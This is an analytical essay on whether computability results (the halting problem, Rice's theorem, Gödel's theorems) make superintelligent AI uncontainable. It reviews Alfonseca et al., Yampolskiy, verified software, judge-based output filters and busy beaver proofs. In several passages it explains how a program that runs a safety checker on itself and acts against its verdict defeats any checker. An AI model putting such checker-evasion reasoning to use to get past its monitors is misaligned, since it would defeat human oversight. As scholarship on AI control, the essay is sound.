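The 2016 abstract called containment impossible in principle, but the 2021 abstract says this only of "total containment". The journal version also adds that the halting theorem doesn't rule out predicting whether some programs halt. A new paragraph after the main result compares containment with other incomputable problems of practical importance, such as verifying source code, where researchers have made progress by accepting approximate solutions. Alfonseca and colleagues write that, in the best case, we would have to live with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". An abstaining checker can avoid the most serious errors entirely, provided that Control blocks every program the checker leaves undecided.

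The discussion included the most important caveat from the start. Alfonseca and his colleagues point out that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee that they are safe. Nobody has proved that opening a phone application will not set off events that lead to the launch of nuclear missiles, but we use our phones every day, confident that this is not one of the "troublesome cases". They write that it is "not obvious" whether we could have the same practical confidence in a superintelligence, and that computability theory "cannot answer this question". Their theorem therefore does not establish how dangerous a superintelligence would be, or how likely a good but imperfect checker would be to miss the danger. Alfonseca's personal view was less guarded. Pearson (2016), a journalist at Motherboard, quotes him as writing that it would not be feasible to make sure such an AI never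 harms humans.

The theorem is also about predicting harm, which is only one way of preventing it. The paper reproduces Bostrom's list of methods for controlling a superintelligence, which includes physical isolation, inferior hardware and triggers that shut the AI down if it becomes too dangerous. None of these requires a program like Harm. In the paper's model, a supervisor could let HaltHarm run and refuse to carry out the operation HarmHumans when the program reached it, which would prevent the harm without predicting it. Real harms aren't labelled in this way, and recognizing them in time may be very difficult, but that difficulty doesn't follow from the halting problem. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey accurately describes the result as the inability to prevent harm "by recognizing the intent ahead of time".

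Alfonseca and colleagues also argue from Rice's theorem that we may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived, because no program can decide whether an arbitrary machine displays superintelligence. This overstates what the theorem rules out. If people watch a machine solve many problems that had defeated every human expert, they have good evidence that it is superintelligent, even without a test that works for all possible programs.

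### Robots, gatekeepers and one-sided evidence

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, had already used the halting problem to argue that engineers could not program weapons to act morally in every situation. They used a series of trolley problems, thought experiments in which someone must decide whether to divert a runaway vehicle. In the early cases, there is no right choice or the agent lacks the information to find it. The last case has a right choice, and the agent has the information needed to find it.

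An engineer with a criminal past delivers the software for a railway switch, including its source code. A robot must detain her if the software could ever direct a train onto a track where people are working, and release her if it could not. The source code determines which decision is right, but no algorithm can make the right decision for every such program.

The engineer also promises that her software always finishes quickly, in time proportional to the length of its input. Englert and colleagues prove that this promise doesn't help the robot, even though it rules out infinite loops. Given any program B and input y, we can write a new program A that accepts an input of n symbols, simulates the first n steps of B on y, and goes to the dangerous instruction only if B has stopped by then. A always finishes quickly, and some input leads it to the dangerous instruction if and only if B eventually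 stops on y. A robot that could always tell whether such an input exists could therefore solve the halting problem. The promise limits how long each run lasts, but there are still infinitely many inputs to consider.

They explicitly make no claim about whether a human guard could do better than the robot, and they grant that such cases may be rare and artificial. They recommend making the manufacturer responsible for supplying a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. They also foresee that a government whose autonomous weapons have committed a war crime might misuse their theorem by calling the crime a provably unavoidable exception and refusing responsibility.

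Watching a program for long enough can confirm that it opens the safe, but not that it never will. Pérez-Acle shows that other rules are even harder to check, such as a rule that a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives, or a rule that it must eventually answer every request. For these rules, no procedure can confirm every violation, and none can confirm every case of compliance. Pérez-Acle adds that the theorems are worst-case statements, which neither give a probability of harm nor make gatekeeping hopeless.

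Newer papers make related arguments. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider argues that incomputability, incompleteness and other limits together make complete control unattainable. Complete control here requires that people can fully predict what the AI will do. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the argument to systems that rewrite their own code.

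### An order to disobey

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, tries to prove something broader than the failure of a checker: that people cannot have both safety and complete control over an advanced AI. He distinguishes four types of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger tells it to stop:

- Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
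- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it has decided that the passenger needs exercise.

Only his argument against explicit control uses self-reference. He modelled it on Gödel's proof and on the liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is false":

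- O1. An AI is under explicit control only if it obeys every order literally.
- O2. Someone gives it the order "Disobey!"
- O3. If the AI obeys, it has to disobey, so it violates the order.
- O4. If the AI disobeys, it violates the order too.
- O5. No AI is therefore under complete explicit control.

Yampolskiy contrasts this with "draw a four-sided triangle", which is merely impossible to carry out. The difference is real, and it shows what is wrong with applying the result to AI. An order can be treated as the set of outcomes in which the AI has obeyed it. For "Stop the car", this is the set of outcomes in which the car stops, and for "draw a four-sided triangle" it is the empty set. For "Disobey!", the set would have to contain exactly the outcomes it does not contain, and no such set exists. The person who gives this order has therefore not asked for anything that the AI could refuse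 to do.

O5 is therefore true only in the sense that no agent can literally obey an order that cannot be consistently obeyed. A soldier or a waiter would fail in the same way, and we would not call either out of control. An AI that replied that the order made no sense and then waited for the next one would be as easy to control as before. The paradox shows a limit of literal obedience as an ideal, but it gives no reason to expect an AI to resist orders that do make sense, such as an order to shut down.

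Yampolskiy had rejected that ideal earlier in the same paper. He wrote that a machine that follows orders precisely is not desirable, partly because people may give it conflicting or paradoxical ones. His case against the other types of control is that delegated control would put the AI in charge of a humanity whose values it had changed, and that implicit and aligned control trade some safety for some control. These are claims about values and autonomy, and they need their own evidence because the paradox doesn't support them.

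Yampolskiy is more careful about the result in the survey he wrote with Mario Brcic. They sort impossibility theorems by the type of obstacle and record whether each has been proved. They list uncontainability as proved, citing Alfonseca and colleagues, and uncontrollability as proved "under degenerate conditions". Brcic and Yampolskiy explain that the uncontrollability proof covers only explicit control and applies equally to attempts to control a human being, or even oneself. They call this counter-intuitive and ask for a better definition of control. They do not count two other familiar claims as proved in general, that people cannot switch off an intelligent agent and that nobody can explain its decisions. They also conclude that probabilistic guarantees of safety are attainable even where perfect ones are not.

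### People above machines, machines beyond people

In Lucas's contest, a person outside a machine recognizes a truth that the machine cannot prove, which is meant to show that people surpass machines. The containment argument is used to argue that people cannot contain an AI, because the AI can have a copy of their checker and act against its verdict.

The two conclusions are in tension. Theorems about computability apply to checkers that are programs, and to human inspectors only if some program would reach the same verdicts. To suppose that such a program exists is to accept a form of mechanism, the thesis that Lucas and Penrose reject. Someone who accepts their argument therefore cannot assume that a harmful program that defeats every mechanical checker would also defeat a human one. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper and pencil "is in effect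 a universal machine". This means that people can compute whatever a machine can, but it does not rule out that they can do more. Englert and colleagues avoided the difficulty by leaving human agents out of their claim.

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) uses Turing's theorem to argue, as Lucas did, that people differ from machines. It treats the halting problem as a fundamental limitation of all artificial agents, and compares its significance to that of Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". It also describes the problem as if no machine could predict whether a given program halts on a given input, although for any single case some program gives the right answer. Even if we correct this, the theorem separates people from machines only if people can settle a set of halting questions that no single program can settle in full. Lucas and Penrose at least argued for a premise of this kind.

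The table compares the two families. Its right-hand column uses the combined program HaltHarm(Q, Q), which shows the diagonal step.

| | Gödel's theorem against mechanism | The halting problem against containment |
|---|---|---|
| What the list contains | the statements that a machine can produce as true | programs and their inputs, with the checker's verdict on each |
| What refers to itself | the Gödel sentence, which in effect denies its own provability | a program that runs the checker on itself |
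| What the flip does | turns "provable" into "not provable" | turns "harmful" into running forever, and "harmless" into doing harm |
| Who supposedly fails | the machine | the people who rely on the checker |
| Who supposedly escapes | the human mathematician, who sees that the sentence is true | the AI, whose harmful act the checker does not foresee |

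## First check: does the theorem cover all programs or the one in question?

The containment argument begins with a theorem about all programs and ends with a conclusion about one program, a superintelligence. The theorem amounts to this:

For every checker, there is a program on which it gives a wrong answer or no answer.

To conclude that nobody can check a particular AI, we would need a different claim:

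There is a program on which every checker gives a wrong answer or no answer.

The second claim does not follow from the first, and it is false. Any given program either harms people or doesn't, so a checker that always prints "harmful" or one that always prints "harmless" is right about it. Lucas needed only a claim of the first form, because he could pick a new sentence for each machine. Someone arguing against containment can't pick a new program for each checker, because the AI is fixed and its engineers can choose a checker to suit it.

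A checker that is right by luck is no use to an engineer, who needs a reason to believe the answer. But then the question is whether people can find a proof about the program in front of them, and the halting theorem doesn't answer that for any particular program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) illustrated this in its 2021 reply to Alfonseca and colleagues with Pythagoras's theorem, which we can prove even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

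### An argument that would rule out calculators

If the step from all programs to one program were valid, it would work for any property, including the ability to add. Let T be a Turing machine, and consider this program:

```
program Add(a, b):
    run T for a steps
    if T has stopped:
        return 0
    otherwise:
        return a + b
```

If T never stops, Add returns the right sum for all whole numbers a and b. If T stops after a thousand steps, Add is wrong whenever a is 1,000 or more. A checker that could tell, for every program, whether it adds correctly could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

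An engineer who builds a calculator needs one program that adds and a proof that it does. She doesn't have to sort all possible programs into those that add and those that don't, and she has no reason to put T in hers. Yet the containment argument's reasoning would imply that nobody could be sure a calculator adds.

The example shows that the inference is invalid. It doesn't show that a safe superintelligence would be as easy to write as a calculator, and CSER did not claim this. In its reply, CSER accepts that complex programs may have consequences nobody foresees, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

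Computer security has a similar theorem. In *Computer Viruses* (1984), the computer scientist Fred Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly modified. Suppose a detector identifies every virus correctly. Cohen described a program that runs the detector on itself, infects other programs if the answer is "not a virus", and otherwise infects nothing. The detector is wrong about this program either way.

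Cohen's theorem is correct, and companies have sold useful antivirus software since he published it. The theorem means only that no program can catch every virus without ever flagging a harmless program. Cohen also saw that a computer that accepts nothing from outside cannot catch a virus, but its users would have to give up sharing programs and data.

The precedent is only partly reassuring, because most computer users can tolerate missing a virus occasionally, whereas Alfonseca and colleagues are worried about an AI that might do irreparable damage the first time a checker misses it. For such an AI, we would want a checker whose only mistakes are false alarms.

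### Blocking every doubtful program

Suppose a checker answers only "harmless" or "don't know", and Control, the program that decides whether an AI may act, lets a program run only if the checker answers "harmless". If the checker is sound, no harmful program runs.

The diagonal instance for this checker is a program that runs the checker on itself and harms people if the answer is "harmless". A sound checker has to answer "don't know", so Control blocks the program. If the program had run, it would have received the same answer and harmed nobody, so Control has blocked a harmless program. This is a failure under the containment paper's "if and only if" definition, but blocking the program seems to deprive nobody of anything useful.

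The theorem implies that a sound checker will leave some harmless programs undecided, but not that anyone will want to run them. If an engineer proves that one of them is harmless, she can add it to the programs that the checker accepts. These additions never make the checker complete, just as adding Gödel sentences never completes a formal system, but the checker may come to cover every program in use. Linux already relies on an incomplete checker. When users load small programs into its kernel, a verifier rejects any that it cannot show to be safe, including some safe ones.

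The theorem also does not determine how much a cautious checker would block. If the checker answered "don't know" about every AI worth having, blocking all doubtful programs would mean sealing AI off and giving up its benefits. Whether this approach is practical therefore depends largely on whether engineers can write useful programs that a checker recognizes as safe.

### Programs built for checking

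Engineers can make halting easier to check by choosing a more restricted programming language. In some languages, the number of times a loop will run must be fixed before it starts. Every program then stops, so a checker can always answer "yes" when asked whether a program halts. Nobody can write the contrarian Q in such a language, because Q needs to be able to loop forever.

A diagonal argument shows that this restriction excludes at least one function a computer can calculate. Number all the programs in the language that turn one whole number into another, and let g(n) be the output of the nth program on the number n, plus 1. A computer can calculate g(n) for every n, since all the programs stop. But g differs from the first program's function at 1, from the second program's at 2, and so on. No program in the language therefore computes g, although few people will ever need it.

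Even if every program stops, it may still be undecidable whether a program causes harm, as Englert and colleagues showed with their railway software. Engineers must also limit the inputs or find a proof that covers all of them.

The programmer can supply that proof along with the program. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea in the 1990s and called it proof-carrying code. The recipient publishes a safety rule, and the producer sends a program with a formal proof that it obeys the rule. The recipient then uses a small checker to verify the proof line by line. This mechanical check always finishes, although a search for a proof may not. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the recipient rejects any program that arrives without a valid proof.

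Engineers have verified substantial programs in this sense. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the seL4 kernel, about 8,700 lines of C code, meets its specification. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls access to memory and hardware.

Alfonseca and colleagues argued in their 2016 preprint that formal verification is available only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. They concluded that it cannot help to contain a superintelligence, because its programmers would use a Turing-complete language, one that can express every computable function. But seL4 is written in C, which is also Turing-complete apart from the limits of real memory, and anyone can write Q in C. seL4 could be verified because of the way its programmers wrote that particular program.

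The labor required has been a more serious obstacle. Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years. A proof also guarantees only the property that was proved. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size does not rule out such a crash on longer inputs, or wrong answers on inputs of any size.

Melo and colleagues want to build AI models on the same principle. They would start with a finite set of components that engineers have already proved to be aligned, and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. "Aligned" here means that the judge from their proof accepts everything the model produces. The permitted combinations form an infinite list of AI systems, all aligned by construction.

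Their simplest construction is a filter. The judge checks the model's output, and if the judge rejects it, the system instead returns a default output that the judge is certain to accept. The system therefore satisfies the judge on every input, whatever the model does. This is consistent with the undecidability theorem in the same paper, because the judge checks each output after the model has produced it and before it has any effect, so nobody has to predict the model's behaviour.

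The filter works only if the model stops, since otherwise there is no output to judge. An ordinary feed-forward neural network always stops, because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. A language model keeps producing text until it generates an end marker. It might never generate one, so developers set a maximum length.

Agents are a harder case because an agent may call a language model repeatedly until it finishes a task, and this loop may run forever even if each call stops. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. A judge that accepts each output has also not assessed what the outputs do together.

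Melo and colleagues argue that alignment becomes decidable once a system is certain to halt. This is correct if every input has a fixed length of L bits, as in their example, because a checker could then in principle try all 2^L inputs. The railway theorem shows that halting is not enough without such a limit. They also warn that a decidable system may turn out to be misaligned, and that engineers could use the same methods to build one that is provably misaligned. They expect the main practical difficulty to be defining the judge.

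### The five-state machines

Programs that nobody designed to be checked are harder to check. The busy beaver problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, gives some idea of how much harder. It concerns all Turing machines with n states and two tape symbols, each started on a blank tape. Some stop and the rest run forever. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine that stops.

No program computes S(n) for every n. As Stérin explains in *Coq proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, someone who knew S(n) could run any n-state machine for S(n) + 1 steps and, if it was still running, conclude that it would never stop. For any fixed n, however, there are only finitely many machines, so some finite table correctly lists whether each one halts. The halting theorem doesn't settle whether people can find that table.

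Alfonseca and colleagues used the busy beaver problem in their preprint to illustrate how hard containment would be. In 2016 mathematicians knew S(n) only up to n = 4. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine in 1989 that stops after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody knew whether another five-state machine ran longer before stopping. Researchers believed that about 40 irregular machines would never stop, but had no proof. These machines are much simpler than the AI programs in everyday use. Alfonseca and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that inspecting a superintelligence for harm would be harder still.

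In July 2024 an online collaboration announced that it had determined whether each five-state machine halts. Of the machines that halt, Marxen and Buntrock's runs the longest. According to bbchallenge's *BB(5) = 47,176,870*, a contributor known as mxdys wrote the proof in Coq, a program that checks each step, and independent experts confirmed that the formal theorem states what it should. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as the first new busy beaver value in over 40 years.

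A five-state machine has ten rules. Each rule is "stop" or one of 20 instructions, so there are 21^10 machines, or about 17 trillion. The proof shortens the list by leaving a rule blank until the machine first reaches it, so one partly specified machine stands for many complete ones. This reduces the number to 181,385,789.

The proof applies a series of deciders to these machines. Stérin defines a decider as an algorithm that always finishes and returns HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN, so it is an abstaining checker. The collaboration proved in Coq that whenever one of its deciders returns HALT or NONHALT, the answer is right. The table gives approximate counts.

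| Method | Machines decided |
|---|---|
| Running the machine until it stops or starts to repeat itself | 175,373,810 |
| Finding a closed set of configurations that contains no stop | 6,011,759 |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Reducing the machine to another one on the list | 14 |
| Writing an individual proof | 13 |

The first method settled almost 97 per cent of the machines. The second combines four deciders, which look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one but no stopping one, and that the machine can never leave. If such a set exists, the machine runs forever. Engineers often use the same idea to verify software, and call the property that defines the set an invariant.

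The deciders returned UNKNOWN for 13 machines, and contributors wrote a separate proof for each. One of the 13, Skelet #1, begins to repeat itself only after 10^51 steps, too many to simulate one at a time, and each repetition takes more than eight billion steps.

The collaborators also maintain BusyBeaverWiki, a reference site with a monthly report on their research. The site's *TMBR* (2026) records that Marcelo Fornet used Claude in July 2026 to translate the proof for all but two machines into Lean, a different proof checker. Translations for the other two followed within the month.

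The machines that Alfonseca and colleagues mentioned therefore all have proved answers now. They were unsolved in 2016, but the halting theorem gave no reason to expect them to stay that way. Still, the whole project took 62 years, and each additional state makes the problem far harder.

### Antihydra and the 215-state machine

In May 2024 contributors ran the five-state deciders on 181,851 undecided six-state machines, leaving 35,788 undecided. BusyBeaverWiki puts the number at 999 on 31 August 2026 and 608 on 30 October, counting machines known to be equivalent as one. Its September report names the increasing use of AI solvers as a large factor in the recent progress.

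The six-state problem was still unsolved in late November 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, and its solution depends on a machine called Antihydra. Anyone can follow what Antihydra does in ordinary arithmetic. Begin with the number 8 and a counter at 0, and repeat two steps:

- If the number is even, add 2 to the counter. If it is odd, subtract 1.
- Add half the number to itself, rounding the half down.

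The machine stops if the counter ever reaches −1. The number goes from 8 to 12, 18, 27, 40 and 60, and the counter from 0 to 2, 4, 6, 5 and 7. For the counter to reach −1, the sequence would need, at some point, to have produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

Contributors have followed the sequence for 2^38 steps, and the counter is now above 2^37. If odd and even numbers came up at random with equal probability, the chance of the counter ever falling to −1 would be less than 1 in 10^28,000,000,000, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*. But the sequence isn't random, and nobody has proved that it behaves enough like a random one. Brubaker, in *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra*, writes that the question seems beyond any known mathematical technique.

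CSER claimed in its reply that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Antihydra makes this less reassuring. Nobody designed the machine to be difficult; it turned up in a search through all the six-state machines, and nobody has managed to prove whether it halts. It contains no copy of a checker and does not react to predictions, so its difficulty doesn't come from a diagonal construction. A proof may still exist, but for now a cautious checker would have to answer "don't know" and block the machine.

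For some larger machines, we know that a particular formal system contains no proof that they run forever. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a formal system that contains nearly all of ordinary mathematics. One such machine lists every proof in ZF and stops if it finds one of 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but there is no proof in ZF that it does. Such a proof would amount to a proof in ZF that ZF is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

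Such machines can be small. In 2016, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson constructed the first explicit Turing machine whose halting ZF cannot settle. It used a different mathematical statement and had 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists a machine with 432 states from August 2025 and one with 215 from 21 October 2026. Language models helped find or verify several of the latest machines. The smallest possible number of states is between 6 and 215, and Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20.

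The 215-state machine comes closest to being a program that cannot be checked, and a diagonal argument is the reason. But the limit is relative to ZF. Someone who believes that ZF is consistent already has a reason to believe that the machine runs forever, and can prove it formally by adding the consistency of ZF as an axiom. The extended system then cannot prove whether another machine stops, just as the mechanist in Lucas's contest always faces another Gödel sentence. A harmful AI could exploit this limit only if its behaviour depended on whether such a machine stops.

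A program's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to analyze. Engineers have verified a kernel with thousands of lines of code, but no one has proved whether a certain Turing machine with six states halts. The kernel's programmers had reasons to expect each part of it to work, and could turn those reasons into a proof.

### General-purpose AI, trained networks and an open world

A defender of the containment argument may accept all this but reply that a superintelligence, unlike a kernel, will probably write and run programs of its own, and that, by diagonalization, no checker can predict what every program will do. CSER answers that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, yet we don't call people unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for choosing the programs they carry out. This fairly answers the claim that generality makes prediction impossible,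 but a person's reasons don't guarantee good behaviour.

Verified kernels provide a better answer because their guarantees can cover whatever programs users install. The seL4 proofs show that, in a suitably configured system, a program cannot alter memory it has no permission to alter, whatever instructions it executes. Rice's theorem applies only to properties that some programs have and others lack. Every program in such a system leaves the protected memory alone, so there is no need to check each one.

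This works if the harm has to pass through a channel that engineers can close. It doesn't help if the AI can do harm through its permitted outputs, such as bad advice that people follow.

Trained networks raise another difficulty. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights until it performs well, but doesn't explain why it works. A network is more like a busy beaver machine than like seL4, because people find it by a search and have to understand it afterwards. This is a serious obstacle to verification, but it doesn't come from a diagonal argument. A feed-forward network stops on every input, so its behaviour on all inputs of a fixed length is decidable. But trying every input would take far too long, and a shorter proof needs an understanding of the network that people may not have.

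An AI also acts in a world much less orderly than the inside of a computer. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of assembly code were correct. A proof about an AI would also need assumptions about people, institutions and other AI systems, and some of those assumptions would probably be wrong.

Alfonseca and colleagues include some of this openness in their argument by making the state of the world the AI's input. Unlimited inputs can make a question undecidable for programs in general, but one proof may cover infinitely many inputs to a particular program, as it does for a program that adds. A false assumption about the world is a different problem, which even a machine that solved the halting problem could not correct.

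Finally, people may be unable to define harm precisely enough for any checker. A memory error has a short technical definition, but harm to people does not, and a checker could let an AI cause any type of harm the definition leaves out. The theorem doesn't support this objection, because Alfonseca and colleagues assume that people have defined harm perfectly. Anyone who doubts that assumption would have reason to worry about containment even if the halting problem were solvable.

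## Second check: who is assumed to be consistent or accurate?

Lucas's argument needs a person who can see that the Gödel sentence G(F) is true. In 1960 the philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that Gödel's theorem gives the person only this:

If F is consistent, then G(F) is true.

F proves this too, so the person needs some other way of knowing that F is consistent.

Lucas (2003), in *Satan stultified*, an answer to his critics that he first published in 1968, picks out the step that Putnam rejected. It goes from the first of these claims to the second:

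- I can see that, if F is consistent, G(F) is true.
- If F is consistent, I can see that G(F) is true.

A woman with a lottery ticket can see that if it has won, she is rich. It doesn't follow that if it has won, she can see that she is rich, because she may not have heard the result.

Lucas answered that anyone who grants that F is consistent can follow Gödel's proof and see that G(F) is true. But a woman with a lottery ticket can also suppose that it has won and conclude that she is rich, and she still doesn't know whether she is. F can also derive G(F) from the supposition that F is consistent, so this reasoning doesn't yet distinguish Lucas from F.

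### Recognizing consistent systems

Most mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Lucas needs the same confidence about every consistent system that a mechanist might name. In *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, the philosopher Raatikainen shows why this is demanding by adding Goldbach's conjecture to Robinson arithmetic, a weak system with seven axioms. If the conjecture is false, Robinson arithmetic can verify a counterexample by calculation, so the new system is inconsistent. If the conjecture is true, all eight axioms are true, so the system is consistent. Anyone who knew whether this system was consistent would therefore know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

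The same construction works for any claim that a certain computation never stops. A person who could always tell whether a system is consistent could therefore solve the halting problem. Raatikainen sees no reason to believe that people can do this. He adds that mathematicians' confidence in consistency varies by system. It is almost complete for Peano arithmetic, somewhat weaker for Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, and weaker still for systems with axioms about enormous infinite sets, where the main evidence may be that nobody has found a contradiction yet. Nobody can be more certain of G(F) than of F's consistency, because the two are equivalent.

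Penrose thought we could recognize the soundness of any system that captured our own reasoning, because its axioms would seem obviously true to us and its rules would be ones we already rely on. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, replied that such a system might be a simulation of a whole brain, which takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert this program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be about as complicated as the brain. We could use them every day and still be unable to tell, by looking at them, that they are valid.

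Lucas might try to do without this knowledge by answering every machine with its Gödel sentence, whether or not the machine is consistent. Krajewski proved that this fails, and *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng 2020) restates the result. Suppose that a computable rule supplies, for every consistent machine, a sentence that the machine does not produce. Some machine k produces exactly the sentences that the rule supplies. If those sentences were consistent, k would be a consistent machine, and the rule would supply a sentence that k does not produce. This is impossible because k produces every sentence the rule supplies, so the sentences must be inconsistent.

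This is a diagonal argument against Lucas. The Gödel sentences of consistent machines are all true, so the contradiction comes from the inconsistent machines. No program can separate the two groups, and Lucas will contradict himself if he follows a rule. If he avoids contradiction by recognizing the consistent machines non-mechanically, he is relying on the ability his argument was supposed to establish.

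### Correcting mistakes, and asking the mechanist

Lucas (1961) already saw part of this difficulty. He admitted that people contradict themselves, but called their inconsistencies "mistakes rather than set policies". An inconsistent formal system can prove every statement, whereas people refuse to assert most things and withdraw something when they notice a contradiction. He concluded that people are fallible rather than inconsistent, and that a fallible machine that corrected itself would still have a Gödel sentence it could not prove.

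This shows that people dislike contradictions, but their beliefs may still contain one that nobody has noticed. Lucas himself mentioned the example of naive set theory, which lets any condition define a set. It was part of ordinary mathematical thinking before anyone found that it was inconsistent, yet the mathematicians who relied on it did not assert that 0 = 1. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people might reason by a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement.

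Machines can also reject contradictions. Lucas discussed one that, when it proves both a statement and its negation, rejects the one with the longer proof. He objected that this is arbitrary, because a rule of inference shouldn't be valid on some occasions and invalid on others. His objection is reasonable if we want a model of ideal reasoning. But mechanism is a claim about what people can actually establish, and people who find a contradiction don't always know which premise to drop either.

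He also argued that we have to assume our own consistency for thought to be possible. We may have to, but needing an assumption doesn't make it true. A mechanist can even agree that everyone makes this assumption, as long as nobody claims to have proved it, since no consistent machine could prove its own consistency.

*Satan stultified* contains a more ingenious reply, in which Lucas gets the missing premise from his opponent. A mechanist who claims that F is equivalent to Lucas must believe that F is consistent, since an inconsistent machine would not be a model of him. Lucas imagines asking the mechanist, who may be Satan, whether F proves G(F). If the answer is yes, F is inconsistent and therefore isn't Lucas. If the answer is no, F doesn't prove every sentence, so it is consistent. G(F) is then true, and Lucas can assert it although F can't prove it.

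But Lucas has now learned from an outside source that F is consistent. Chalmers points out, in discussing Penrose, that F could also be given this premise from outside and conclude without contradiction that G(F) is true. Lucas and F can both derive G(F) if they are given the premise, and otherwise both can establish only that G(F) is true if F is consistent. Lucas would object that F with an extra premise is a different machine, but by the same standard, the extra premise makes him different from the Lucas the mechanist described.

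The mechanist's assurance about F may also be too weak to give Lucas the proof he needs. Raatikainen points out that someone could have good empirical evidence, short of mathematical certainty, that a particular system F matches human reasoning. Lucas could then believe G(F) on that evidence, but he wouldn't have proved it. Mechanism, as a thesis about what people can prove mathematically, doesn't imply that F proves everything people have good evidence for.

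### Not knowing which machine one is

Paul Benacerraf, another philosopher, tried in 1967 to find out what Gödel's theorems do imply about people. He showed that a contradiction follows if three things are true of some system F:

- I can prove that F contains basic arithmetic.
- I can prove that everything F proves is something I can prove.
- F proves everything I can prove.

A mechanist needs only the third. I may be able to prove everything F proves without being able to prove this about F. Benacerraf concluded that if I am a machine, I may be unable to find out which machine I am.

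He also stressed that a person's ability to establish G(F) depends on how F is described to them. For example, a program could list the theorems of Peano arithmetic while searching for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, and start listing every sentence if it finds one. If the set theory is consistent, this program lists exactly the theorems of Peano arithmetic. But someone who is certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent may still doubt that the program is, because its consistency also depends on the set theory. A program that matched a human mind could be far harder to assess.

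Lucas made two objections to Benacerraf. He thought that "you are a machine, but nobody can say which" has no content, and compared it to an answer from the oracle at Delphi. But the claim does have definite consequences, such as that people can't solve the halting problem. Lucas also accused Benacerraf of claiming that some machine is equivalent to a person while knowing, for each particular machine, an argument that it isn't. This would be a serious fault, but Benacerraf denied that there is such an argument for every machine, because the argument needs a premise about consistency that the person may be unable to establish.

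The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Lucas suggested in a later reply that other mathematicians and computers could help him find the Gödel sentence of a very complicated system. They could, because finding the sentence is mechanical once someone has specified the system, but knowing that the system is consistent is not a mechanical task.

Logicians have since made Benacerraf's conclusion precise. They add a symbol for "it is knowable that" to the language of arithmetic, lay down basic principles for it, and ask which versions of mechanism are compatible with those principles. Raatikainen summarizes the results of William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson:

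| Claim by an idealized mathematician | Does it contradict the principles? | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| What I can know is the output of some machine | no | Reinhardt |
| I can know, with certainty, that what I can know is the output of some machine | no | Carlson |
| There is a particular machine that I can know, with certainty, produces what I can know | yes | Reinhardt |

Carlson's theorem is especially damaging to Lucas's argument. Carlson showed that, under these principles, a machine could even know for certain that it is a machine, as long as it didn't know which one. This isn't evidence that people are machines, but it means Lucas needs more than the idea that a mathematician can reflect on what she knows.

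### Certainty about one's own reasoning

Penrose designed his second argument to avoid these problems. Ada, the mathematician in the earlier example, doesn't have to inspect F. She supposes that she is F and infers that F is sound from her certainty that her own reasoning is sound. This leads to a contradiction, which Penrose attributes to her supposition that she is F.

Chalmers found the argument much stronger than Lucas's and admitted that he saw no immediate refutation. On reflection, he blamed Ada's certainty about herself. His proof, which Daryl McCullough suggested to him, adapts a result of the logician Martin Löb. It assumes that Ada can do basic arithmetic and that four other things are true of her:

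- If she can establish a statement, she can establish that she believes it.
- She knows this about herself.
- She knows that if she believes a statement and believes that it implies another, she believes the other too.
- She is certain that she doesn't believe a contradiction.

The diagonal lemma provides a sentence N that is equivalent to "Ada does not believe N", and Ada can prove the equivalence. If she believed N, she would believe that she believes it. She would also believe that she doesn't, because this follows from N. She would therefore believe a contradiction.

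Ada can follow this reasoning herself. Since she is certain that she believes no contradiction, she concludes that she doesn't believe N. But this conclusion is equivalent to N, so she comes to believe N and therefore believes a contradiction.

The proof never assumes that Ada is a machine. Penrose derived a contradiction from "I am F" together with certainty about one's own soundness. But that certainty leads to a contradiction on its own, so "I am F" need not be false. Chalmers concluded that we may well be sound but can't know it beyond all doubt.

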